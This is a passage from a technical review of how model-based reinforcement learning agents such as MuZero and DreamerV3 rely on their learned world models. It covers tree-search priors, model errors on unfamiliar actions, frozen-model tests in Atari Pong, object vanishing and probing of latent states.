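Editing the latent state would then show where the effect arises. If the experimenter changes the ghost only in the imagined states that g produces, and leaves s⁰ alone, the policy prior at the root stays the same, so any change of move must come through the search. The ghost is hard to find among thousands of numbers, however. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a MuZero-style agent, COMET, that could make this easier. COMET keeps a separate vector for each object in the scene and runs its search over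 the whole set, so an experimenter could swap one object's vector without changing the others. It also learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each object that controls the object's influence on the policy and value outputs. Vakhitov and colleagues call these weights "causality scores" but caution that they measure learned relevance, not independently identified causal effects. A high weight on a ghost would therefore be a reason to run the edit, which would still be needed to test the ghost's effect.

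## How far MuZero's choices depend on its learned model

The predictions MuZero's model makes about a ghost can affect the next move only through the tree search. The search examines some moves more than others, guided by the policy prior, which is the network's first guess at good moves. If the prior is confident, a correct prediction of danger can have almost no effect on the move MuZero chooses.

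### The rule for choosing what to simulate

Each simulation starts at the root of the tree, which stands for the current situation, and works its way down. At every node, the search follows the action a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through a. P(a) is the prior probability of a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a from this node, and N is the total for all actions there. The factor c is the weight on the prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues let c grow slowly with N, but in a search of 50 simulations it stays within 0.003 of 1.25.

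The Q term favours actions with good predicted outcomes. The other term favours rarely tried actions with a high prior probability. For each action, this second term grows with √N while the search picks other actions and shrinks each time the search picks that one. Untried actions have a Q of 0, and the search rescales the values it has found to run from 0 to 1.

After its simulations finish, MuZero picks each action a with a probability proportional to N(a)^(1/T), where N(a) is the number of times the search visited that action. In Atari, the temperature T falls from 1 to 0.25 during training. The value estimates affect this choice only by influencing the visit counts.

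### A correct prediction of danger that changes almost nothing

Suppose there are two actions, A with a prior of 0.98 and B with a prior of 0.02. Let c be 1.25, let the search run 50 simulations, and let ties go to A. After n simulations, all of them on A, the scores are

A: Q(A) + 1.225 × √n / (1 + n)

B: 0 + 0.025 × √n

If the model assigns A a value of 0.5, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.175 just before the last simulation. The search never tries B, and at this rate would first try it at simulation 494.

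If A now leads into a hazard and the model predicts it correctly, A's value drops to 0, the lowest possible. B overtakes A only when 0.025 exceeds 1.225/(1 + n), so n must be more than 48. The search first tries B on simulation 50 and ends with 49 visits to A and 1 to B. At a temperature of 1, the agent still walks into the hazard 98 per cent of the time, exactly as often as if it followed the prior alone. At a temperature of 0.25, it avoids the hazard about once in 5.8 million moves.

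In this example the hazard is in the latent state and the model's value for A is right, yet the hazard has almost no authority over the move. Small changes in the prior make a large difference:

| Prior for B | Value of A | Value of B | B first tried on simulation | Final visits, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 | never | 50 to 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 49 to 1 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 24 to 26 |
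| 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 to 41 |

More simulations would also help. With a prior of 0.02 and a value of 1, B would overtake A on simulation 99.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, explain why the search behaves this way. They prove that the visit counts track the solution of an optimisation problem, which is to find the probabilities y that maximise

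Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(P, y)

The KL term measures how far y departs from the prior, and λ is c√N / (N + A), where A is the number of actions, so the prior has less influence as the search gets longer. With two actions, λ is 0.17 after 50 simulations and 0.04 after 800.

However, the visit counts can lag well behind this solution, because an action that the search discovers to be good late on needs many more visits before the counts reflect its value. If simulation 50 reveals that B is worth 1, the exact solution gives B a probability of 83 per cent, while the visit counts give it 2 per cent. Grill and colleagues propose acting on the exact solution instead, and agents that did so outperformed the original algorithm, especially when there were few simulations.

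A search can do worse than the prior it started from, as Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) show in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. In their counterexample, three actions have values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that tries the two most probable actions and takes the better one earns 0. Sampling from the prior without any search earns 0.2 on average, because it sometimes picks the third action. If only the third action is safe, the agent that searches never picks a safe action, even though both of its simulations are perfectly accurate. Danihelka and colleagues avoid this by choosing the actions to search at random, without repeats, favouring probable ones. They prove that the result is at least as good as the prior if the values are correct.

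*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that filling in estimated values for actions the search has not visited can leave a lot of probability on those actions. This may be catastrophic where a single bad move, such as a step off a cliff, ends the episode. The paper's agent uses the filled-in values for learning but acts only on actions it has simulated.

A prior of 0.98 on a dangerous action would seldom last through training if the hazard were common. The policy network is trained to match the search's visit counts, so each search that shifts a few visits to the other action, B, raises B's prior in later searches. MuZero's training also mixes random noise into the prior at the root. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* uses a mix of one quarter noise for most tasks, which would raise B's prior from 0.02 to 0.14 on average. The main concern is therefore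 a rare hazard on a path that has nearly always been safe.

### Model errors on actions the agent seldom takes

The worked example assumed that the model's value estimate for the hazard is correct. The value errors that He and colleagues found make this doubtful for actions the agent rarely takes. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness. They also trained 20 on Breakout, although their table of settings lists only ten random seeds for that game.

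For a given state and sequence of actions, the measure is the absolute difference between the discounted sums of the real environment's rewards and the model's predicted rewards. It does not use the value network. For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew within the model's training unroll length of ten steps (five in Breakout), so unrolling the model further than in training can't explain the growth.

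They then evaluated every action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. The error was higher for less likely sequences, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with training, perhaps because a more experienced agent varies its behaviour less and so collects less data about the alternatives.

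An unlikely action sequence might just be a bad one, so He and colleagues also tested sensible policies. They saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Every model was most accurate on the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better policies that the same agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies' rewards to differ. Over 50 steps, the effect was stronger in every environment. If a model doesn't assign a higher value to a better policy, the search is unlikely to move towards that policy.

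### Searching with the learned model and with the true one

To find out how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search with either MuZero's own model or the real rules of the environment, and with either MuZero's own prior or a uniform one, which rates all actions equally. They also replaced the value network's estimates at the ends of the branches with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model's predictions.

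| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, MuZero's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | some success, far below the true model | better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | better than the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | fails completely | improves with more simulations, never beats the prior alone |

Even in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the gains over the prior were small compared with those from the same search with the true model. The model's errors therefore limited the planner there.

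MuZero's prior saves time and also keeps the search where the learned model has data. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, replacing the prior with a uniform one hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true model. With the learned model, adding simulations did not quickly close the gap between the two priors. In Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues found that the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions with MuZero's prior than with a uniform one, and that the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller.

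### The untried escape and the untried disaster

The model is therefore least reliable about the actions that matter most in an emergency. An agent that has always taken the same corridor has little data on the side door. If the corridor catches fire, the model may undervalue the door, and the door's low prior makes the search unlikely to explore it. Both faults make the agent more likely to take the burning corridor.

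The two faults have opposite effects when the agent has never tried a disastrous action. Suppose the side door leads to a stairwell with no stairs, and the model, which has no training data on the stairwell, assigns it a high value. A search with a uniform prior would favor the door. A low prior steers the agent away from it, whether or not the model represents the drop. An observer who sees the agent avoid the stairwell could easily conclude, wrongly, that its world model represents the danger.

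Flattening the prior is therefore a poor general remedy for the problem in the worked example. It would let a correctly predicted hazard change the move more often, but it would also send the search into regions where the predictions are wrong. The net effect depends on whether the model overrates or underrates unfamiliar actions, and He and colleagues report only absolute errors, which don't show the direction.

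### What planning adds in training and in play

In 2020, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues published the earliest broad test of MuZero's reliance on search, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They separated three uses of the search: setting the policy network's training targets, choosing the actions that generate training data, and choosing actions after training. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks and scored them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

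A variant that looked only one step ahead in training and used no search at the end had a median score of 46.7. Deep search for the learning targets alone raised this to 68.5, and deep search for collecting data alone raised it to 66.7. With both, the median was 90.3. Search at test time accounted for the remaining ten points or so, but these were spread very unevenly:

| Task | With search at test time | Policy network alone | Policy network alone, as a score out of 100 |
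|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, a double pendulum (reward) | 620 | 203 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go (games won) | 72% | 40% | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (reward) | 788 | 692 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (levels solved) | 97% | 85% | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman (points) | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (reward) | 886 | 840 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman (points) | 310 | 300 | 96.8 |
| Hero, an Atari game (points) | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3 |

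In Ms. Pacman, MuZero's model contributes to play mostly through the weights it helped train, as DreamerV3's does. A policy network that learned from searches to turn away from ghosts will keep doing so when search is switched off. If removing search doesn't change the agent's behaviour, that shows only that this agent no longer needs rollouts in that situation.

Schrittwieser and colleagues had already seen a similar contrast between Go and Atari. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect simulator, even when searches ran for ten seconds, about a hundred times as long as in training. Longer searches helped much less in Atari. An agent could also learn Ms. Pacman well with six simulations per move, too few to try all eight of the game's actions.

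One result in Ms. Pacman bears more directly on the ghosts. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real game and ran 625 simulations per move, scores more than doubled. With the learned model, longer searches brought no detectable gain. The learned model clearly left out useful information about the next few seconds of the game, and the ghosts that Guei and colleagues found blurred in its states are an obvious candidate. The comparison somewhat favours the real game, which also gives the search facts that the agent cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

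Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with breadth-first search. This method tries every action at one depth before going deeper, ignores the prior and picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once, yet choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy network alone. The simulator makes no prediction errors, so the fault had to lie in the value network, whose estimates were apparently unreliable for positions the agent's policy rarely reaches. A single push in Sokoban can make a puzzle unsolvable, so overrating one such position is enough to lose.

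### An accurate model with inflated values

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar failure in simulated robots to its cause. The agents controlling these robots sample sequences of motor commands instead of using MuZero's tree search. They roll each sequence forward three steps in the model, add a value estimate for the final state, and carry out the first command of the best sequence.

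The experiment added this search to MR.Q, an agent that learns a model only to improve its internal representations and normally chooses actions with a policy network. For comparison, it removed the search from TD-MPC2, which was designed to use it. In a task where a two-legged figure has to run, the two agents' forecasts of total value were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 12.5 for MR.Q and 12.2 for TD-MPC2. Search lowered MR.Q's score by 263 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 158. In a task where a humanoid has to stand, MR.Q's forecasts were about ten times as accurate as TD-MPC2's, but search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

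Chang and colleagues attribute the damage to overestimated values. During training, the agent takes the actions that search chooses, but the value function is trained as if the policy network would choose the next action. Its training therefore relies on value estimates for actions the agent seldom tries, and these tend to be too high. Search makes this worse because it picks the candidate with the highest estimate, which is often the most overestimated one. Adding search to MR.Q increased overestimation in nearly every environment.

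To remedy this, a new agent, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate. Suppose that an unfamiliar path ends in a fall and is worth 0, that a familiar one is worth 5, and that three value functions rate the unfamiliar path at 9, 8 and 1. A planner that uses their average, 6, takes the unfamiliar path, while one that uses their minimum, 1, stays on the familiar path. With this change and a few smaller ones, MRS.Q beat all the agents it was compared with on three of four benchmarks.

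Replacing the minimum over all ten value estimates with the usual minimum over a random pair hurt performance most in complex tasks where an episode can end early. It made no difference in the suite of tasks without early endings. A value function that misses a fatal fall makes a large error, so caution should help most where such falls are possible. The same caution would also reject an untried escape, since a single low estimate is enough to rule it out.

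A search can miss the safe action even when the model's predictions are perfect. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which, in each state, one action moves the agent forward and all others trap it for good. With ten actions and 1,000 randomly sampled sequences, the chance of finding a sequence that avoids the trap is 63 per cent if the search looks three steps ahead, but about one in ten million if it looks ten steps ahead. An escape that takes ten exact moves would be just as hard to find, although a good policy prior would greatly improve the odds.

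### Resetting one network at a time

Another way to measure how much an agent relies on a component is to damage that component and see what the agent can still do. Andrews, Garibbo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering brain-wide planning strategies with deep RL*, trained MuZero on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They then reset either the value network or the policy network to random weights. They were interested in parallels with brain injuries, but the results also bear on how MuZero chooses.

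Without its value network, the agent did about as well as before on puzzles close to or moderately far from the solution, but made about ten times as many errors on the most distant ones. Without its policy network, it did more than ten times worse at every distance. Extra simulations made up for the loss in both cases, and with enough of them the agent without a policy network matched the intact one.

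That recovery is good evidence that the search uses the model. A policy network with random weights contains no information about the puzzle, so the improvement had to come from the predicted consequences of moves and the estimated values of those consequences. The results are preliminary and come from one small puzzle with fixed rules. Andrews and colleagues did not reset the dynamics network, which would have been the most direct test of how much the agent depends on its predictions of the next state.

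### Why the model still counts as used

MuZero's model still contributes to its choices. Search nearly doubled the share of Go games won and tripled the reward in Acrobot. He and colleagues found that full MuZero played substantially better than its policy prior throughout training in all three environments they tested. Some of that gain may come from the value network, which the search also uses. But search still improved on the prior in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander after they removed the value network, and the model is the only plausible source of that improvement.

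In Breakout, the corresponding gain disappeared without the value network. The search may have helped there mainly by applying the value network to several possible next states. He et al. suggest that, in general, MuZero's model similarly works mostly as a richer way of computing values and policies, and less as a simulator for discovering new behaviour.

These experiments all switch off, replace or damage a whole component, so they measure how much the agent relies on the component's contents as a whole. A Go agent that wins 72 per cent of its games with search and 40 per cent without it could gain that entire advantage from predicting territory and still overlook one kind of threat. Search made no difference to the score in Hero, but rollouts could still save the character's life on occasions too rare to show up in an average.

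The search rule also affects how to interpret single-variable experiments. If an experimenter edits a ghost in MuZero's imagined states and the move stays the same, the edit may have had no effect on the model's predictions, or it may have lowered the move's value while the prior kept its visit count high. Recording Q(a) as well as the visit counts would distinguish these cases. Repeating the edit with a flatter prior, or with several hundred simulations, would show whether the prediction of danger can change the move once the search visits the alternatives often enough.

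## Strong agents with faulty world models: DreamerV3 and four others in Atari

In Atari Pong, some agents beat the built-in opponent almost 21–0 with world models that lose track of the ball. This may be surprising, because these agents learn their policies from imagined games and lack MuZero's search, which can correct a policy at the moment of acting. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), which introduced an Atari agent called IRIS, said that an agent with a flawed world model will learn suboptimal policies, however many imagined games it plays.

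### DreamerV3's state, heads and imagined practice

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe DreamerV3's state as two parts, which the agent updates whenever it receives a new image xₜ:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

The recurrent state h summarises the past. Before the new image comes in, the network f computes h from the previous h, the previous z (a set of discrete codes) and the last action a. The encoder q then combines h with the new image and outputs probabilities, from which the agent samples the new z. In Pong, z could hold the ball's position and h its direction of travel, which a single image doesn't show.

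A rollout has no new images, so another network, the dynamics predictor, has to guess z from h alone:

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The model feeds this guess and an action back into f to get the next h, and repeats the two steps to produce an imagined sequence. Three other networks, called heads, take both h and z as input. One predicts the reward, another predicts whether the episode continues (c = 1) or ends (c = 0), and the third, a decoder, reconstructs the image.

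All these parts learn together from recorded play:

loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss trains the three heads. The dynamics loss moves the predicted ẑ toward the encoder's z, and the representation loss makes z easier to predict. The dynamics and representation losses have no effect once the mismatch between ẑ and z is below 1 nat.

Training pushes DreamerV3's state to include things that MuZero's can omit, such as a flower bed that the reward ignores, because the decoder redraws the picture less accurately without them. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals on 14 tasks, they found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal, and much less on the signals from predicting rewards and values.

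The actor and critic learn from 16-step rollouts that start in recorded situations. For each imagined step, the algorithm estimates a return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate and γ is a discount of 0.997. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to the critic. At the last step, R equals the critic's estimate.

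A fatal hazard affects the return in this formula through c. Suppose the immediate reward is 0 and the term in brackets is 5. If the model predicts that a ghost ends the game here, c and the return are both 0. If the ghost has vanished from the rollout, c is 1 and the return is 4.985, so training can make the actor more likely to walk into ghosts.

### How a hazard can reach the actor

DreamerV3 runs no rollouts while it plays, so a ghost can affect the agent's next move only through the current h and z, which the actor takes as input, or through the effect of earlier training on the actor's weights.

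This separates the encoder's ability to register the ghost in a real image from the dynamics predictor's ability to keep the ghost in its predictions through a series of imagined steps without an image. An agent with a good encoder and a poor dynamics predictor could still dodge ghosts if it somehow learned to.

### Five models of Pong

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined world models separately from the agents that had trained with them. They trained DreamerV3 and four other agents on Pong for 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. Of the other four, DIAMOND generates images directly with a diffusion model, TWISTER and STORM use transformers to predict Dreamer-style latent states, and Simulus turns images into discrete tokens and predicts those. All five agents alternate between playing the real game, updating the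 world model on recordings of that play, and improving the policy inside the world model.

Lu and colleagues froze each trained model and had it generate a game of Pong lasting up to 512 steps. A separate policy, trained on the real game, chose actions based on the generated images. All five models produced visible errors. Balls and paddles disappeared, the ball reversed direction without hitting anything, and paddles failed to respond to actions.

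The generated games looked consistent when the agents' own policies chose the actions, but not when an outside player did. The models had therefore learned to predict the kind of play they had seen most. Lu and colleagues judged the games by eye and give no count of errors. A ball missing from a picture may also still be in the latent state, as MuZero's decoded Breakout pictures showed.

Lu and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on pictures. They trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using that agent's usual training procedure, and then tested that policy on real Pong. The return is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

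| Agent | Example of an error in the generated game | Return of the original policy | Return of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | ball disappears | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | player's paddle disappears | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | ball and paddle interact wrongly | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | ball reverses for no reason | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | paddle ignores the action | 18.7 | −21.0 |

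Four of the agents nearly always beat the opponent, but the policies trained in their frozen models lost badly. DreamerV3 was less clearly a strong agent, because with this little training it lost by five or six points on average. Its score seems to drop less mainly because it started closer to the minimum score.

Each figure comes from a single training run and averages 20 games. DIAMOND's new policy varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. Nobody knows how much any of the results would change with a second training run, but chance is unlikely to explain falls of 29 points or more in four different designs.

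### The same test in 26 games

Lu and colleagues repeated the test on the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark, leaving out DIAMOND because it would have needed more than two weeks of computing per game. The new policy scored lower than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. Across the four agents, it scored lower in 93 of 104 comparisons, tied in four and scored higher in seven. These are again single runs, but the direction is consistent.

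The Ms. Pacman results fit the pattern. DreamerV3's score fell from 2,954 to 419, TWISTER's from 2,351 to 979, Simulus's from 947 to 620 and STORM's from 2,168 to 60. Random play scores 307. Lu and colleagues didn't check whether ghosts vanished from these models, so it is unclear why the scores fell.

STORM's results suggest that a lost object can't be the whole explanation. Its new policies scored exactly 0 in 13 games, and random play beats that score in 12 of them. In Pong, the main fault in STORM's model was that the paddle did not respond properly to actions. A policy can't learn which action is best from a model where every action leads to the same outcome. If other games have the same fault, a policy could repeat one useless action, especially since Lu and colleagues tested nearly all policies by always taking the most probable action.

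### How a good policy can come from a model that loses the ball

Part of the answer is that the original policy never had to rely on a long imagined game. DreamerV3's rollouts start from a real situation, with the ball in view, and last 16 steps. If the model had a 1 per cent chance of losing the ball at each step, the ball would survive 85 per cent of these rollouts, but only 0.6 per cent of 512-step games. The critic also learns directly from recorded rewards, with 0.3 times the weight of imagined ones, so it can learn that a situation tends to end in a lost point even if the rollouts don't show why.

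Short rollouts can't explain why the new policies did so badly, because the original policies trained with the same procedures. Unlike the originals, the new policies trained in frozen models, whose errors were never corrected. Suppose a model stops predicting the ball whenever the paddle is in the top corner. The opponent can't score without a ball, so training inside the model can favour moving to the corner. In normal training, the agent tries this in the real game and loses points, and the model's next update uses the recording of those losses. If the model is frozen, the error stays and the policy keeps exploiting it.

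Lu and colleagues suggest that the world model works mostly as a local source of extra training data. It generates variations on the agent's recent experience while new experience keeps updating it, and it need not simulate the whole game reliably. They tested this by stopping the model's updates partway through training while the agent kept playing and its policy kept learning. Every run lasted one and a half times the normal training period.

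| When the model's updates stopped | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| Halfway through the normal period | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| Three quarters of the way through | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At the end of the normal period | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

DreamerV3 supports the hypothesis most clearly. Its policy had already learned to score some points against the opponent, but after more practice in a frozen model it got the minimum score. DIAMOND lost about 5 to 9 points. TWISTER lost less than 2 points after the earliest freeze but 12 to 14 after the later ones. Simulus did slightly better with a frozen model, and STORM did much worse after an early freeze but not after a late one. The earliest freeze did the least damage in DIAMOND and TWISTER, though it should have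 done the most if continual updating were the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues conclude that updating explains part of the gap.

In this table and the previous one, Simulus scored 18.9 when an experienced policy continued in the frozen model, but −11.6 when a new policy had to start learning there. STORM scored 20.0 and −21.0 in the same two conditions. A model can evidently be good enough for an experienced policy to maintain a skill but too poor for a new policy to learn it. This fits the observation that generated games looked right when the agent's own policy was playing. A model may therefore represent a hazard adequately along the agent's usual path but not on the approaches that a new or changed policy would try.

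A policy can learn entirely inside a fixed model if the model is good enough. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play, without practicing in the game. They attribute this to a world model that accurately predicts how objects interact, which they say earlier world models could not do in complex environments.

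### Why reconstruction neglects small objects

DreamerV3's decoder loss rewards representing everything in the picture, but in proportion to its area. A ball of 2 × 2 pixels covers 4 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 × 64 image, or about 0.1 per cent. If the ball is white (1) on a black background (0), leaving it out adds 4 to the total squared error. An error of 0.03 in the brightness of every pixel adds about as much. A model with limited capacity can therefore reduce its loss about as much by slightly improving the background shade as by representing the ball.

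Okada and Taniguchi (2020) found this problem in the first version of Dreamer and, in *Dreaming*, called it "object vanishing". They replaced the decoder with a training signal that rewards telling different images apart. Their agent got the best scores on five difficult robot tasks in which the original Dreamer missed important objects.

Other researchers have since seen the same problem in Breakout. *Hieros* (2023) reports a model that could not predict the ball's movement, which changes the image very little. It also attributes the failure to a lack of data, since the agent seldom hits the ball early in training and so records few bounces. In *Drama* (2024), the smallest model often left the ball out of its imagined Breakout games, while a larger one usually kept it. The small model did well in Pong, which has no coloured bricks to take up its capacity.

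In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) found that STORM's reconstructions of the video game Hollow Knight showed the scenery accurately but missed the player and the boss (the enemy the player has to fight), which are small relative to the rest of the scene. They labelled the main objects in a few frames, used a pretrained network to track them, and gave the world model a separate vector for each. Across the 26 Atari games, this raised STORM's average score from 114 to 135 per cent of the human level and DreamerV3's from 107 to 119 per cent.

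Zhang and colleagues also wrote that Atari is visually so simple that DreamerV3 and STORM capture its dynamics "almost perfectly". The Pong results are hard to reconcile with that, unless they were judging from games played by the agents' own policies. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) introduced DIAMOND, which generates full images, because compact latent states may drop details that matter for control, but DIAMOND's frozen model still lost a whole paddle.

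### An extra loss on the ball

Lu and colleagues tried to counter the neglect by measuring the error on the ball separately. An image-segmentation model marks the ball's pixels in the recorded games, with m = 1 on the ball and m = 0 elsewhere. The added loss is

ball loss = Σ m(x − x̂)² / max(1, Σ m)

where x is the real image and x̂ the model's version. Dividing by the number of marked pixels makes the result independent of the ball's size. A missing white ball has a ball loss of 1, whereas it adds only about 0.001 to the average error over a 64 × 64 image. Even with a weight of 0.1, the new term makes the ball count about a hundred times as much as before.

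They trained models with and without this term on the same recorded games, three runs of each. New policies then learned from the images that the frozen models generated. For agents whose policies normally learn from latent states, this test is harder than the earlier one.

| Agent | Weight of the ball loss | Return without it | Return with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.1 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
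| DIAMOND | 0.01 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 1.0 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 0.01 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 0.01 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

This is closer to a causal test than the falls in return are, because the treatment targets only the ball and the policies trained in the model change. How well a model draws the ball can therefore influence behaviour through training. STORM is the exception because its main fault was in the response to actions, which drawing the ball better does not fix.

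The gains are probably somewhat inflated because Lu and colleagues tried three weights for each agent and kept the one with the highest return on the same measure that they report. With a weight of 0.01 or 1.0 instead, DreamerV3 scored −21.0, which is worse than with no ball loss. The best weight also changed when they used a different set of recorded games. With that set, Simulus reached a return of 1.0 without any ball loss, so the choice of recordings affected its return more than the loss did.

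None of the policies in the main comparison won on average. The method also requires someone to know in advance which object matters and mark it in the image. That is easy for a ball or a ghost, but a hazard such as a slippery floor may have no outline.

### Putting a Dreamer agent's plan into words

If a world model's rollouts were readable, an overseer could check them for hazards before the agent acts. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) introduces Somniloquy, a system for making rollouts readable. It runs DreamerV3's model and policy forward for up to 16 steps, and a transformer turns the imagined latent states into a description of what the agent will do and what will happen.

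While the agent explores a simulator, hand-written rules describe each short sequence of events using the simulator's true state, and the translator learns to produce the same description from the corresponding latent states. By default, this training also adjusts the world model, which makes the latent states easier to translate. Translation worked about as well when Barker and Leonetti switched that adjustment off, which suggests that ordinary Dreamer states already contain much of the information needed for the descriptions.

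To check the translations, the researchers carried out each plan and compared its description with a rule-generated description of what happened. The overlap in wording was high in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and somewhat lower in a simulated kitchen. In a grid world with random teleporters, they translated 30 rollouts from each starting point, and the share of descriptions naming each destination roughly matched the true probabilities. When a description was wrong, they could not tell whether the world model had predicted the wrong event or the translator had misdescribed the right one.

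Somniloquy can describe an imagined future accurately even if that future did not influence the agent's choice of action. In its acting loop, the actor samples each action from the current h and z, exactly as in DreamerV3, without using the translation. The same state and policy also produce the rollout, so the action and the rollout agree although neither depends on the other. Barker and Leonetti mention a household robot that might carry red wine across a new carpet. If the rollout ends with wine on the carpet, Somniloquy could report the spill in advance, but the robot would still set off. Even when the agent carries out the imagined actions in order, as in the translation tests, it does not compare the plan with an alternative or reject it for its outcome.

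An experimenter could confirm this by adding a spill only to the imagined states, which would change the description but not the robot's next action. Changing the present state could alter both, so editing DreamerV3's recurrent state is the more informative experiment. The forecast can still prevent harm if a person reads it and stops the robot, but then the person is acting on the forecast, not the robot.

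Barker and Leonetti also used training to make the descriptions affect what a policy does. They froze a world model of a small room full of coloured objects and rewarded a new policy at the first imagined state whose description contained the goal, such as going to the red key. For all four goals they tried, the policy succeeded every time in the real environment after 100 updates. Training a new policy in a frozen model worked here, unlike in Pong, perhaps because the room never changed and the model had learned from 50,000 steps of random exploration instead of one agent's behaviour.

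Other designs let rollouts affect which action the agent chooses. Barker and Leonetti point to work by Wu and colleagues, who translate the predicted outcomes of several candidate actions into descriptions, then use those to score the actions. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024) added rollouts to a trained DreamerV3 without training it further. Before each action, the agent imagines up to 16 steps ahead, measures how uncertain the model is about that future, and adjusts h to reduce the uncertainty. The actor then uses the adjusted state to choose the action.

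In a navigation task, this made no difference on average, with scores of 0.66 to 0.67 against 0.68 for the standard agent. In the 8 per cent of episodes where the standard agent scored below 0.25, the average score rose from −0.11 to about 0.61. However, these episodes were selected because they went badly, so almost any change in behaviour would tend to help. In the Atari game Alien, looking one step ahead usually worked best, and longer rollouts often made the results worse.

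These rollouts do affect the action, but they push it towards futures that the model can predict confidently, whether or not those futures are good. If the model predicted a fall into lava with certainty, the rollouts would not change the action. Benfeghoul and colleagues suggest using the critic's reward estimates in the adjustment as a next step, which would make a predicted disaster count against the action that leads to it.

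## Probing and editing the states of IRIS, DIAMOND and DreamerV3

When the ball disappears from a generated game of Pong, the latent state may still hold the ball's position. Researchers have probed and edited the states of IRIS, DIAMOND and DreamerV3, but they measured how the edits changed predictions or probe outputs, not how they changed the agents' actions.

### Reading balls, paddles and scores

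Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND on Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into a 4 × 4 grid of tokens, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens of the next image. DIAMOND generates images with a network that narrows to a bottleneck and then widens. In Breakout, Zhang probed for the ball's horizontal and vertical position, the paddle's position and the score. In Pong, Zhang probed for the positions of the ball and both paddles. The position of the opponent's paddle was the only variable that described another agent.

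The probes learned from 10,000 frames of each game, with the true values taken from the console's memory. Their accuracy is given as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average value, and negative for anything worse. These are the results of the linear probes in Breakout, using the best layer of each world model:

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
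|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
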